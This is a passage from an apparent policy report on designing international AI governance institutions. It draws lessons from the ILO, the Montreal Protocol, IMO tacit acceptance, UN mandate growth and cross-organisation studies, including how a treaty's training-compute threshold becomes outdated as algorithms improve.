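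Xiong (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026) reports that, in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". China's published account mentions no specific safety mechanism. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

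Bessent announced the main result the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by 28 November neither side had explained how the new agreement would work. The principle is also easy to accept, because an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds is "involved", and no foreign inspector could tell how carefully he read it.

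Chips are the benefit that the United States could most easily offer or withhold, and they are still in dispute. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those on Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. The best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. If they catch up sooner, American chips will lose much of their value as a reward for accepting limits, so the United States has a reason to offer the exchange early. Bessent, however, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

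The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will probably take up much of their time. They could make the incident channel useful without settling the dispute over chips, by naming the offices that will run it and listing the incidents each side must report. Those steps would be far easier to agree on than a training limit because they would take little effort and wouldn't require either country to slow down.

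## Changing the design later

If the United States and China put the wrong offices in charge of their incident channel, they can correct the mistake with an exchange of letters, but a treaty organisation with dozens of members is much harder to change. The founders of an AI body will almost certainly get something wrong, because the technology changes faster than states negotiate. Cihon and colleagues warn that if the founders can't correct their mistakes, the body may turn out worse than fragmentation.

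### When a bad body is worse than a patchwork

The warning has three premises: an early design persists, a failed body makes better ones harder to create, and a patchwork of institutions fails less completely than a single one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good central body is worth 10 a year, a patchwork 4 and a bad central body 1. Over 20 years the patchwork is worth 80 and the bad body 20. But if members turn the bad body into a good one after five years, it is worth 5 × 1 + 15 × 10 = 155. It does worse than the patchwork only if that change takes more than about 13 years.

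Founders also have to decide before they know whether their design is good. In the example, a good body is worth 200, a bad body that nobody can ever repair is worth 20, and a patchwork is worth 80. Founding a body is then worth the risk if the chance of a good design is above one in three, because at exactly one in three the average is also 80. So founding a body can be the right choice even if lock-in would make a bad one worse than a patchwork. The example leaves out harm that no later repair can undo, which is a bigger concern for AI than for tariffs.

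The main evidence that a body's original design tends to persist comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), which writes international labour treaties. Western governments founded it in 1919 to offer workers an alternative to communism. They gave half the seats in its main bodies to governments, a quarter to trade unions and a quarter to employers' associations. *Pathology of Path Dependency?* (Baccaro and Mele, 2012) uses the ILO's archives to trace two decades of attempts to reform it.

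Few states were ratifying the ILO's treaties, on average fewer than 13 within five years of a treaty's adoption. In 1997 the director-general, Michel Hansenne, proposed to concentrate on a few basic principles and to let countries that met labour standards put a label on their goods. Members adopted a declaration of principles in 1998, but only the unions clearly supported the label, and the ILO dropped it in 1999. Hansenne's successor, Juan Somavia, wanted closer links with other civil society groups. In 2002 the unions and employers, who agreed on little else by then, secured a resolution that ILO staff should consult them before working with such groups. Employers also resisted attempts to measure labour conditions. When the governing body approved some indicators in 2008, it ruled out using them to rank countries.

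Baccaro and Mele conclude that the ILO's structure gives unions and employers a veto, although the voting rules give neither group one. An ILO treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, and employers hold a quarter, so they need about one government vote in six to block it. The 1919 structure survived partly because most governments paid little attention to reform, and Baccaro and Mele think governments could still take the lead.

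The ILO changed what it produced but hardly changed who had a seat. It adopted two declarations of principle in its first 79 years and three in the next twelve, while the number of new treaties fell sharply. Members of other organisations have changed even their shares of power, usually when a state they needed insisted. Industrial countries, for example, obtained new voting rules at the Seabed Authority as a condition of joining.

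The ILO's history also gives some support to the premise that a weak body can block a stronger one. In 1996 the United States, France and others wanted the WTO to deal with labour standards. Trade ministers refused and declared that the subject belonged to the ILO. According to Baccaro and Mele, many developing countries backed this declaration to keep labour standards out of trade deals, where a violation might have lost them access to markets. They were not trying to strengthen the ILO. A government that dislikes strict AI rules could likewise insist that the UN's Global Dialogue is the proper place to discuss them.

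But a failed body does not always block its successor. Campaigners against landmines left the weapons talks, and in 2006 UN members replaced the discredited Commission on Human Rights with a new council. Neither change depended on the consent of the great powers, but replacing a failed body on frontier training would require the consent of the same few states that had made the original fail.

Whether a patchwork fails less completely depends on the problem. Suppose that five institutions each have an independent 30% chance of failing. The chance that all five fail is about 0.2%, but the chance that at least one fails is 83%. For training officials in poorer countries, one working institution is useful even if the other four fail. For limits on dangerous models, one lenient institution may undo the work of the rest. In practice, the failures are also not independent, because the same governments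 sit in most of the institutions and can block all of them for the same reason.

### How mandates grow without a decision to redesign

A body's mandate can also change without anyone deciding to redesign the body. Since 1946, the UN's main organs have assigned work through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements, according to the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025). The UN's secretariat and peacekeepers cite nearly 4,000 of them to justify their current budgets. More than 85% of these texts have no instructions for review or termination. About 50 of the citations are for tasks that appear inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, which ended in 2015.

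Governments have more incentive to add tasks than to end them. A government that proposes a new task gets the credit while all members share the cost, but trying to end an old one offends whoever proposed it and saves each government little. New tasks also often come with no extra money. In 2024, more than 15% of General Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", over four times the share in 2000. The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025) calls the result a form of institutional debt.

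The number of mandates is a poor measure of waste, though. The UN's review did not judge the merits of any mandate, and it acknowledged that some problems last for decades and need repeated discussion. The blogger casquebleu argued in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* that the review's premise was flawed because mandates do not cause the UN's duplication and inefficiency. In the decade to 2025, UN members created more than 60 committees and other forums that needed the secretariat's support, but also discontinued more than 50.

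UN members have nonetheless found it difficult to prune their mandates. They tried to streamline them as early as 1954. In 2006 they began to examine them one by one, but the process became unmanageable and produced no results. The 2025 review therefore proposed general rules, such as an expiry clause in every new resolution. On 31 March 2026 the General Assembly voted 168 to 4 to adopt a resolution on how to create, carry out and review mandates, according to Global Issues' *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution on Mandate Review* (2026).

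Critics of the World Bank call such expansion "mission creep". States created the Bank in 1944 to finance reconstruction and development. It turned to poverty in the 1970s, lent money in return for economic reforms in the 1980s, and took up the environment and corruption in the 1990s. Its founding articles still required it to consider only economic matters, so its lawyers reasoned that corruption was an economic matter because it harms growth. Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, argued in 2001 that its mission had become too complex to manage. Its defenders reply that money for a school achieves nothing if officials steal it. The defenders have a point about corruption, which strongly affects almost everything the Bank finances, but the same argument can justify nearly any addition. Many additions also came from member governments, which found it easier to give an existing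 organisation a new job than to build another.

An AI body is especially exposed to this because AI affects so many fields. For instance, WAICO's task of promoting global AI governance could cover almost anything its staff or members want to add.

### Adjusting the ozone timetable

Growth of this kind is informal. Formally amending a treaty is usually slow, because an amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. The Montreal Protocol has a faster procedure for chemicals already on its list. The parties can "adjust" how quickly they must phase out these chemicals, and no state has to ratify the new timetable.

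A party must send in its proposal at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may adopt the adjustment by a vote of two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. Six months after the UN notifies the parties, the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

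The parties soon needed this. The original 1987 treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence of damage grew and industry found substitutes, the parties adjusted the target in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996.

A state that joins accepts in advance that others may speed up its obligations, but the procedure applies only to listed chemicals, each group of countries can block a vote, and a party can withdraw with a year's notice after its first few years. HFCs were not on the list, so the parties needed the Kigali Amendment to control them. The amendment took 26 months to enter into force and binds only the states that have ratified it. The United States ratified it in 2022, six years after negotiations ended.

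### Silence as consent at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, deals with the same problem by counting silence as agreement. As IMO's *Conventions* explains, amendments to its early treaties took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had accepted them. Because many states had joined since a treaty took effect, an amendment often needed more acceptances than the treaty had needed. The IMO adopted six sets of amendments to its 1960 treaty on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

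Governments had mostly failed to reply, which under the old rule had the same effect as refusing. The 1974 version of the treaty introduced "tacit acceptance" for its technical parts. An amendment to these parts now takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The standard period for objections is two years, which the IMO can shorten to one, and amendments generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

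A government that overlooks the notice of an amendment can thus be bound by a rule it never discussed. This is tolerable for rules on lifeboats, and a state can still object in time. But under the treaty on pollution from ships, an objecting state's ships may still have to follow the new rules when they visit the ports of states that accepted them.

In 2025 the IMO tried to use tacit acceptance for something much more ambitious. The Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and make ships that exceed the limits pay into a fund. Governments approved the draft in April, though many abstained and the United States was absent. They met again in October to decide whether to adopt it.

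At the October meeting, the United States proposed that the rules take effect only after enough states had explicitly accepted them. Delegates told Argus that this could delay the rules by years. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, also notes that the draft contained fixed dates, so some duties might have begun before the rules were legally in force. Members were close to voting on which procedure to use when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. They agreed by 57 votes to 49 to postpone the matter for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. Postponing the framework required only a simple majority, rather than the two-thirds needed to adopt it.

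The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reported that supporters feared winning the vote too narrowly, because states with more than half of the registered tonnage could still overturn the result by objecting in writing. The postponement also held up three uncontroversial amendments that governments had bundled with the framework, including stricter limits on air pollution in the north-east Atlantic.

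The vote never took place. Governments met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and by then several delegations were arguing that mandatory payments did not belong in that part of the pollution treaty (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*). The governments agreed only on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

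The new text is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the framework had two tiers of emission targets. The new text has a single tier that splits into two later, but it doesn't give the date or the targets. It would also let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, whereas the framework would have made them pay. Tonga complained that the text put off the major fights until the next session.

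The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. He argued that governments still have to agree on guidelines and certification, and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could have made that harder. This is reasonable, since the states that register and inspect the ships also have to enforce the rules. But the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the deadlock to a handful of countries and notes that most others backed the framework's basic design.

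Tacit acceptance saves time only after a meeting has adopted a rule. It may make adoption harder, because a state that dislikes a text can no longer agree to it and then quietly fail to ratify it, so it has to oppose it at the meeting. This hardly matters for technical rules. But a carbon price affects national budgets and whole industries, so it was not a technical question even though it was put in a technical annex.

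An AI body that copied the IMO's procedure would also have to choose its objection threshold carefully. Three small flag states, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, so it takes several states to reach the half needed to block a change. If the threshold were half of the leading AI computing power, the United States could block any change alone.

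### Protocols, reviews and expiry dates

States that don't want to give such advance consent can start with a framework treaty. It sets out aims, regular meetings and reporting, and leaves the demanding rules to separate protocols that each member can choose to join. For example, the Montreal Protocol was added to a 1985 ozone convention that required little beyond research and cooperation, and the Kyoto Protocol was added to the 1992 climate convention.

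Protocols protect consent better than adjustments or tacit acceptance, because a protocol binds only the states that join it. The drawback is that members end up with different obligations, and some join only the framework. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons combines a framework with protocols, and in 1995 its parties used a protocol to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them. But a framework's rules can make new protocols hard to adopt. The convention's parties adopt protocols by consensus, so the structure has not helped them agree on autonomous weapons.

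A review clause requires members to re-examine the rules by a certain date. Members can still refuse any change, so it often achieves little. A sunset clause is stronger because the rule ends unless members renew it. Cihon and colleagues list sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation among the ways to keep an institution adaptable, and argue that brittleness depends far more on such details than on centralisation.

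Sunset clauses work only if members sometimes let tasks end. Suppose a body takes on ten new tasks a year and each expires after five years. If members renew half of the expiring tasks, the total settles at 100. If they renew 90%, it settles at 500. The UN's review found inertia even where instructions for review were clear. For example, the Security Council sent peacekeepers to Cyprus for three months in 1964 and was still renewing their mandate more than 60 years later.

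Expiry can also end a rule that works. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, could be extended only once, for five years. It expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a milder provision that required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This removed the risk of it lapsing, but states without nuclear weapons lost their best chance to demand disarmament in return for renewal. An expiry date gives bargaining power to whoever can most easily do without the rule. For a limit on frontier training, that would probably be the state with the most advanced developers.

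### How a training limit ages

MIRI's draft treaty shows why an AI body needs a fast procedure for at least some changes. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, but as algorithms improved, runs below that limit would produce ever more capable models. Scher and colleagues therefore want the limit to remain adjustable after the treaty takes effect.

The faster algorithms improve, the sooner the limit becomes outdated. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that developers need about six times less computation each year to reach a given capability. At that rate, a run at the limit could achieve after one year what took 6 × 10^24 operations at the start, after two years what took 3.6 × 10^25, and after three years what took 2.2 × 10^26. Scher and colleagues cite a much slower gain of threefold per year.

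These figures have become more worrying since Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026. In it Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The limit in MIRI's draft is 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they close a hundredfold gap in about two years and seven months. If the treaty had taken effect in December 2026, a developer could legally train a model comparable to some of that year's best by the middle of 2029. With a threefold gain each year, it would take a little over four years.

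The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which should slow this down. Some improvements may also work only in very large training runs or need large experiments to discover. But a ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, and ideas already published remain available.

The table shows how much the old limit loosens between the day members adopt a lower one and the day it takes effect. A factor of 10 means that by the time the lower limit takes effect, a run at the old limit can do what would have taken ten times as many operations on the day of adoption.

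| Procedure | Time to take effect | Factor if efficiency triples each year | Factor if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | About 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| New protocol, as in Montreal in 1987 | About 15 months | 4 | 10 |
| Maritime tacit acceptance | 18 to 24 months | 5 to 9 | 15 to 36 |
| Ratified amendment, as in Kigali in 2016 | About 26 months | 11 | 50 |

The Montreal Protocol itself came into force faster than most tacit amendments do, so even ratification can be quick when governments are willing. The table also leaves out the time spent on negotiations, which took years for HFCs.

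Alternatively, the treaty could lower the limit by a fixed factor every year unless members voted to stop it. States would consent to the whole schedule when they joined. But the schedule would depend on a forecast, and the two estimates, threefold and sixfold gains a year, differ by a factor of eight after three years (27 against 216). If members planned for sixfold gains and got threefold ones, they would soon be banning models weaker than those they had meant to allow. It would be better for experts to re-estimate the rate each year, with the schedule as the default when members can't agree on a correction.

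The draft allows clusters of 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, but these could soon exceed a falling limit on training compute. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, such a cluster does about 2 × 10^23 in a year. To keep the same capability out of reach as training becomes six times more efficient each year, members would have to cut the limit to 1.7 × 10^23 operations after one year, which the cluster could exceed in just over ten months. They would therefore also have to permit fewer chips and inspect many more universities and small companies. After about two years and seven months, the limit would fall to 10^22 operations, below which the original draft requires no approval. A compute threshold can delay access to a capability, but members can't keep tightening it indefinitely without an unreasonable burden.

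The EU can already change its threshold of 10^25 operations through a much quicker form of tacit acceptance. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the number without new legislation, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects, normally within three months. EU members could agree to this because they already accept common laws and courts. The United States and China are unlikely to give an international official the same power, although MIRI's draft would let its Director-General change the threshold for 30 days.

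### What should be easy to change

The numbers and lists that depend on technology should be the easiest to change. In an AI treaty, these include the compute threshold, the number of chips exempt from monitoring, the types of chip that count, and the methods for testing models. They belong in an annex that members can adjust within a few months, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone do. No member should be able to opt out of a training limit by objecting to it, because the others would then hesitate to comply.

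States will agree to this only if they can predict how large a quick change can be. The IMO's carbon rules ran into trouble partly because several governments thought a technical annex was the wrong place for a levy. The treaty could cap each quick change, for example by letting members raise or lower the compute threshold at most tenfold a year. Members could then keep up with sixfold gains, but a majority could not use the annex to shut down nearly all AI training overnight. Raising the threshold should take more votes than lowering it, because members can later permit a model they banned by mistake but can't recall one that has spread.

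Adding new issues or functions should require more consent. If members of a body that covers frontier training want to add military uses or inspections to its mandate, they should adopt a protocol that states can decline. This would be slow, but it would prevent the mission drift that critics see at the World Bank. Smaller tasks that the body gives its own staff should expire after a few years unless members renew them and name the budget for them. Emergency warnings and inspections should not expire, because a state with something to hide could then wait until they lapsed.

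The terms that persuaded states to join should be the hardest to change: the body's purpose, its decision rule, the limits on what inspectors may see, and the right to leave. If a simple majority could rewrite these, a cautious state would have to treat every other promise in the treaty as temporary. The inspectors' independence from the staff who arrange access should be equally hard to change, because members who dislike an inspection report will be tempted to weaken this protection.

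Seats and votes need different treatment. They are part of the original bargain, but at the ILO the groups that held seats in one era decided who could hold them in the next. A formula can partly solve this problem. Intelsat adjusted each country's share according to its use of the satellites, and an AI body could recalculate every five years which states count as frontier developers.

The UN's Panel and Dialogue are much easier to change than any treaty body, because a General Assembly resolution created them and a later resolution can replace it. UN members have promised to review the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. They could use the review to ask the Panel for a yearly estimate of how quickly compute thresholds are becoming outdated. No state would give up its right to consent by agreeing to this, and governments with their own thresholds could use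 the estimate immediately.

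## What comparisons across many organisations show

The case for making some parts of a treaty easier to change than others rests on a few well-known bodies, such as the ozone parties, the IMO and the ILO. Single cases can show how an effect comes about, but one can find a case to support almost any rule. Political scientists have therefore compared dozens of organisations and hundreds of treaties. Some of this research explains why states choose a design, and some examines what happens afterwards.

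### Which designs states choose

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assumed that states design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems, and conjectured which problems lead to which designs. They predicted that states would choose a wider scope when many countries with different interests take part, when they disagree over who gets the gains, and when they are strongly tempted to cheat. States would keep adding issues until the difficulty of bargaining over one more outweighed its benefit. Each state would have less power to block decisions as the number of states grew, and the states that contributed most would get the most control.

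All three conditions for a wide scope apply to AI. Cihon and colleagues also mention research linking uncertainty about technology and states' preferences to somewhat more centralised regimes. WAICO only partly fits the conjectures about decisions. It has 38 founding members and, as expected, no national veto, but it gives China no more votes than any other member. MIRI's draft, which gives the United States and China vetoes, is closer to what the conjectures predict for states of very unequal weight.

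The first tests were case studies in the same issue of the journal, including one on airline regulation. They compared the conjectures with the evidence but not with rival theories. For her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos later drew 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security at random from the UN's treaty collection and recorded their provisions in detail. About half had a procedure for settling disputes, and these procedures were more common where states had reason to cheat or could not easily see what the others were doing. Random sampling prevents researchers from choosing only famous treaties, but someone still had to judge how severe each underlying problem was. The data also cover only the text of the agreements, so they can't be used to tell whether the provisions worked.

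States can give up control either by delegating tasks to international staff or judges, or by pooling authority, which means accepting votes that no single member can block. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, found that organisations with more members and a wider scope delegate more, which they explain by the higher cost of managing complicated cooperation. With Tobias Lenz, they extended the work to 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010 in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019), which distinguishes general-purpose organisations, such as the African Union, from task-specific ones, such as the World Health Organization. General-purpose organisations mostly have fewer members, who share some history or identity, and they tend to take on new policy fields over time. Task-specific ones recruit more widely and mostly keep to their field.

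Hooghe, Lenz and Marks think that states need some sense of community before they will sign a contract whose later content they can't foresee. But their measures come mainly from formal rules, and a sense of community is hard to separate from geography and trade. Members of a global AI body would have little in common, and AI affects nearly every field of policy. If Hooghe, Lenz and Marks are right, the United States and China would probably accept a defined list of tasks sooner than a general mandate to govern AI.

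### Majority votes and the number of decisions

These studies try to explain why organisations are designed as they are. In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) examined how design affects what an organisation produces. They counted the decisions made by the main intergovernmental body of 30 organisations, half of them global and half regional, from 1980 to 2011. The European Union adopts hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen, so they compared each organisation with its own past. A score of 1 means that an organisation decided as much as before, and a higher score means that it decided more.

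Organisations with more majority voting increased their output more in the long run. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile on the voting-rule scale (0.12 to 0.37) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the output score. The score is logarithmic, so this is not a rise of 14%. For comparison, the EU's score rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty had extended majority voting, which amounted to about 120 more decisions. The result is consistent with the theory of voting thresholds, in which decisions are easier to reach when fewer members have to agree.

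Delegation had the opposite effect. A move from the lower to the upper quartile of delegation was associated with a fall in the short-term score from 1.14 to 1.02. For the Whaling Commission in 1991, that would have meant four resolutions instead of six. Sommerer and colleagues found little sign that staff had taken over decisions from governments. They think governments may spend time supervising the staff instead of making decisions.

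They also found that more access for outsiders such as campaign groups, companies and scientists went with a fall of 0.17 in the long-term score where majority voting was rarest and a rise of 0.24 where it was most common. A single government with a veto can cancel whatever the outsiders contribute. This matters for AI because companies have much of the expertise, and a body that invites them in but decides by consensus may have longer meetings and gain little from their involvement.

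Scope made no clear difference, although Sommerer and colleagues had expected issue linkage to help. The test was weak because it compared each organisation with its own past, and an organisation's scope seldom changes much from one year to the next. The measure also counts policy fields, up to 25 of them, so it would hardly register the difference between an AI body that covers only training limits and one that also covers access to chips.

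The result for majority voting is fragile too. It is statistically significant only when the calculation adjusts for both lasting differences between organisations and events that affect all of them in the same year. There are good reasons to make both adjustments, but a robust effect would depend on them less.

A more serious weakness of counting decisions is that a decision may not solve anything. After talks on a plastics treaty failed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater wrote in *Nature* that many environmental treaties produce plenty of meetings and decisions but have very little impact. They call this "institutional paralysis", according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. This is an expert judgement, not a statistical result, but a count of decisions would rate the kind of organisation they describe too highly.

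### Independence on paper and in practice

*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) uses a measure that comes closer to results. It draws on performance ratings of 53 international organisations by the governments of Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and Denmark between 2008 and 2013. Most of these governments considered whether an organisation achieved its aims, controlled its costs and responded to the people it dealt with. Lall then surveyed all 53 organisations about how they worked in practice and gave each up to six points for independence from governments. Three points were for having staff propose policies, draft the budget and prepare the governing body's agenda. The other three were for majority voting, donations from outside government and income that the organisation earned itself. Lall also gave each organisation a second score by applying the same six criteria to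 its founding texts and other formal rules.

Each additional point for independence in practice was associated with a performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with only 0.02 for independence on paper, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two independence scores differed, after rounding, in almost four-fifths of the organisations. Lall argues that they differ because governments want an effective organisation when they found it but later want to use it for their own purposes, and nobody can force them to respect the powers they gave its staff.

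Formal structure can be a poor guide to how an organisation is rated, as the World Food Programme (WFP) and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) show. Both deal with food security and have nearly every state as a member. Each has about 4,000 staff and an executive body on which around a quarter of the members serve three-year terms. Yet in a comparison of 50 organisations, the WFP had the eighth-highest rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest. Some of the gap may arise because the WFP delivers food, which donors can see and count, while much of what the FAO provides is advice and statistics.

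The ratings came from rich donor governments, which might favour organisations that serve their interests. But the five governments mostly agreed with one another, and their ratings matched surveys that included people in developing countries fairly well. The data are a snapshot, so it is harder to tell what caused what. Governments may leave an organisation alone because it is already doing well, and Lall ran the survey after most of the ratings had appeared, so it can't show that independence came first. Because the six points go into one total, the result could also owe more to majority voting or private money than to the powers of the staff. It therefore doesn't contradict the finding that delegation is associated with fewer decisions.

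More than three-quarters of the 53 organisations work in development, education, the environment, humanitarian aid or health. Much of their work is helping people and governments that want help. The evidence is therefore more relevant to WAICO's training programmes than to an inspectorate, which would visit data centres whose owners would not want inspections.

Lall expects staff to keep their independence when their work is too technical for governments to second-guess and when they have rich partners who share their aims. AI is technical, but the people who understand it best mostly work for companies. An AI body could ally with those companies to resist governments, but it would then need protection from the companies.

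### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Unlike the comparisons of organisations, a 2022 review by Mathieu Poirier, Steven Hoffman and colleagues measures whether treaties had the effects their parties intended. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier, a social epidemiologist at York University in Canada, answered "Not really" to the question in the title of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

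Poirier and Hoffman summarise the results for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable ones. Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expelling a member, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to have smaller effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text to satisfy more governments. The summary does not give the size of the link between enforcement and a treaty's effects.

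The reviewers planned these comparisons in advance. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement, policy field and the number of countries. This makes it less likely that they tested dozens of features and reported only the one that showed an effect. But the protocol counted "naming and shaming" as a form of enforcement, while the later summary gives only harder penalties as examples and treats transparency separately. The finding may depend on how the reviewers defined enforcement.

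The reviewers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an effect by its statistical uncertainty, so that they could compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. A small effect in a large dataset can therefore score as high as a large effect in a small one. Economists have trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries over many decades, so trade treaties may look more successful partly because the data on them are better. The treaties listed as having "no measurable effect" also include some that hardly anyone has studied well.

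The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty in the review, which linked it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. That is plausible, but every UN member except the United States has joined this convention, so there are almost no non-members for comparison.

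Inspection can still be useful for AI. Oversight of a human rights treaty often means that a committee reads governments' reports on themselves, and no other government loses much if those reports are false. If an inspection exposed a secret American or Chinese training run, the other side would resume its own training, which would be a penalty even if the treaty mentioned none.

### How a useless rule can look effective

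In all these studies, it is hard to isolate the effect of a single design feature. If states choose a design to suit the problem, as Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assumed, treaties with a certain feature will also differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, governments may agree to inspections mainly where they have little to hide, and the problem would then have been easy even without inspections.

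The table shows how misleading this can be. It describes 100 invented treaties: 50 on easy problems, 80% of which succeed, and 50 on hard problems, 20% of which succeed. Inspection has no effect on whether a treaty succeeds, but states include it in 40 of the treaties on easy problems and only 10 of those on hard ones.

| Problem | Successes with inspection | Successes without inspection |
|---|---|---|
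| Easy | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Hard | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| All treaties | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that inspection more than doubles the chance of success.

The error can also make a useful rule look harmful. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to build more centralised institutions when the temptation to cheat is stronger, so hard problems would get the stronger rules. Suppose that inspection adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success, but that states use it in 40 hard treaties and 10 easy ones. Treaties with inspection then succeed 26 times out of 50 (52%), and treaties without it succeed 34 times out of 50 (68%). Correcting for the bias requires knowing which kind of problem gets the stronger rules.

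A dispute over the International Monetary Fund's treaty shows how hard it is to establish from real data whether legal commitments change what states do. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons reported that states which had accepted a legal duty under the treaty not to restrict foreign payments mostly honoured it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that states accepted the duty when they were already inclined to comply, and that the commitment itself did little to constrain them. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared states that accepted the duty with states that had been similar beforehand but did not accept it, and still found that the commitment had an effect.

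Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing like with like. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues left trade and finance treaties out of their test of enforcement. Including them would have made enforcement look more effective than it is if trade is an easier field. Sommerer and colleagues compared each organisation with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences between organisations that stay the same over the years, but not the effect of changes that happen at the same time. If governments introduce majority voting just when they begin to agree more, the number of decisions would have risen even without the new voting rule.

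A sample of existing organisations also leaves out every body that states tried and failed to found. A demanding rule might cause nine negotiations out of ten to fail and still look excellent in the one that produced a treaty. Among the studies of bargaining, Poast's included failed talks for this reason.

### Rules or power

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the power and interests of states, would say that selection accounts for nearly everything. John Mearsheimer argued in 1994 that institutions reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on state behaviour. If so, the founding text only records what the great powers want, and they would get it under any voting rule.

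Some of the evidence supports them. Lall found that formal rules predict little, and that states interfere with organisations despite those rules. Power also influences what founders write into treaties. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* summarises a study of founding treaties, which were more likely to contain vetoes or exit clauses when the founders were very unequal in power. The treaties tended to include one safeguard or the other, not both. WAICO fits this pattern, since its members have no veto but can leave with a year's notice.

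But those safeguards are also hard for realists to explain. The study behind the article describes them as insurance for the weak, and weaker states would have no reason to ask for protection that never worked. Koremenos and colleagues similarly reply that states fight over design because it affects what they get, and that states can't quickly rewrite it when power shifts. The founders of the UN gave Germany and Japan no permanent seats on the Security Council, and the two countries still have none despite decades of economic weight. However, the fact that states fight over design is weak evidence that it matters, since governments also fight over symbols, so the reply needs an account of how a design could make a difference.

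A central body can help members cooperate by giving them information. The International Coffee Organization collected importers' reports of the coffee they had received, so members did not have to rely on what exporters said they had shipped. This made cheating easier to detect without making any member more powerful. A central body also makes agreement easier to reach. WAICO's 38 founding members would need 703 separate talks if they negotiated in pairs.

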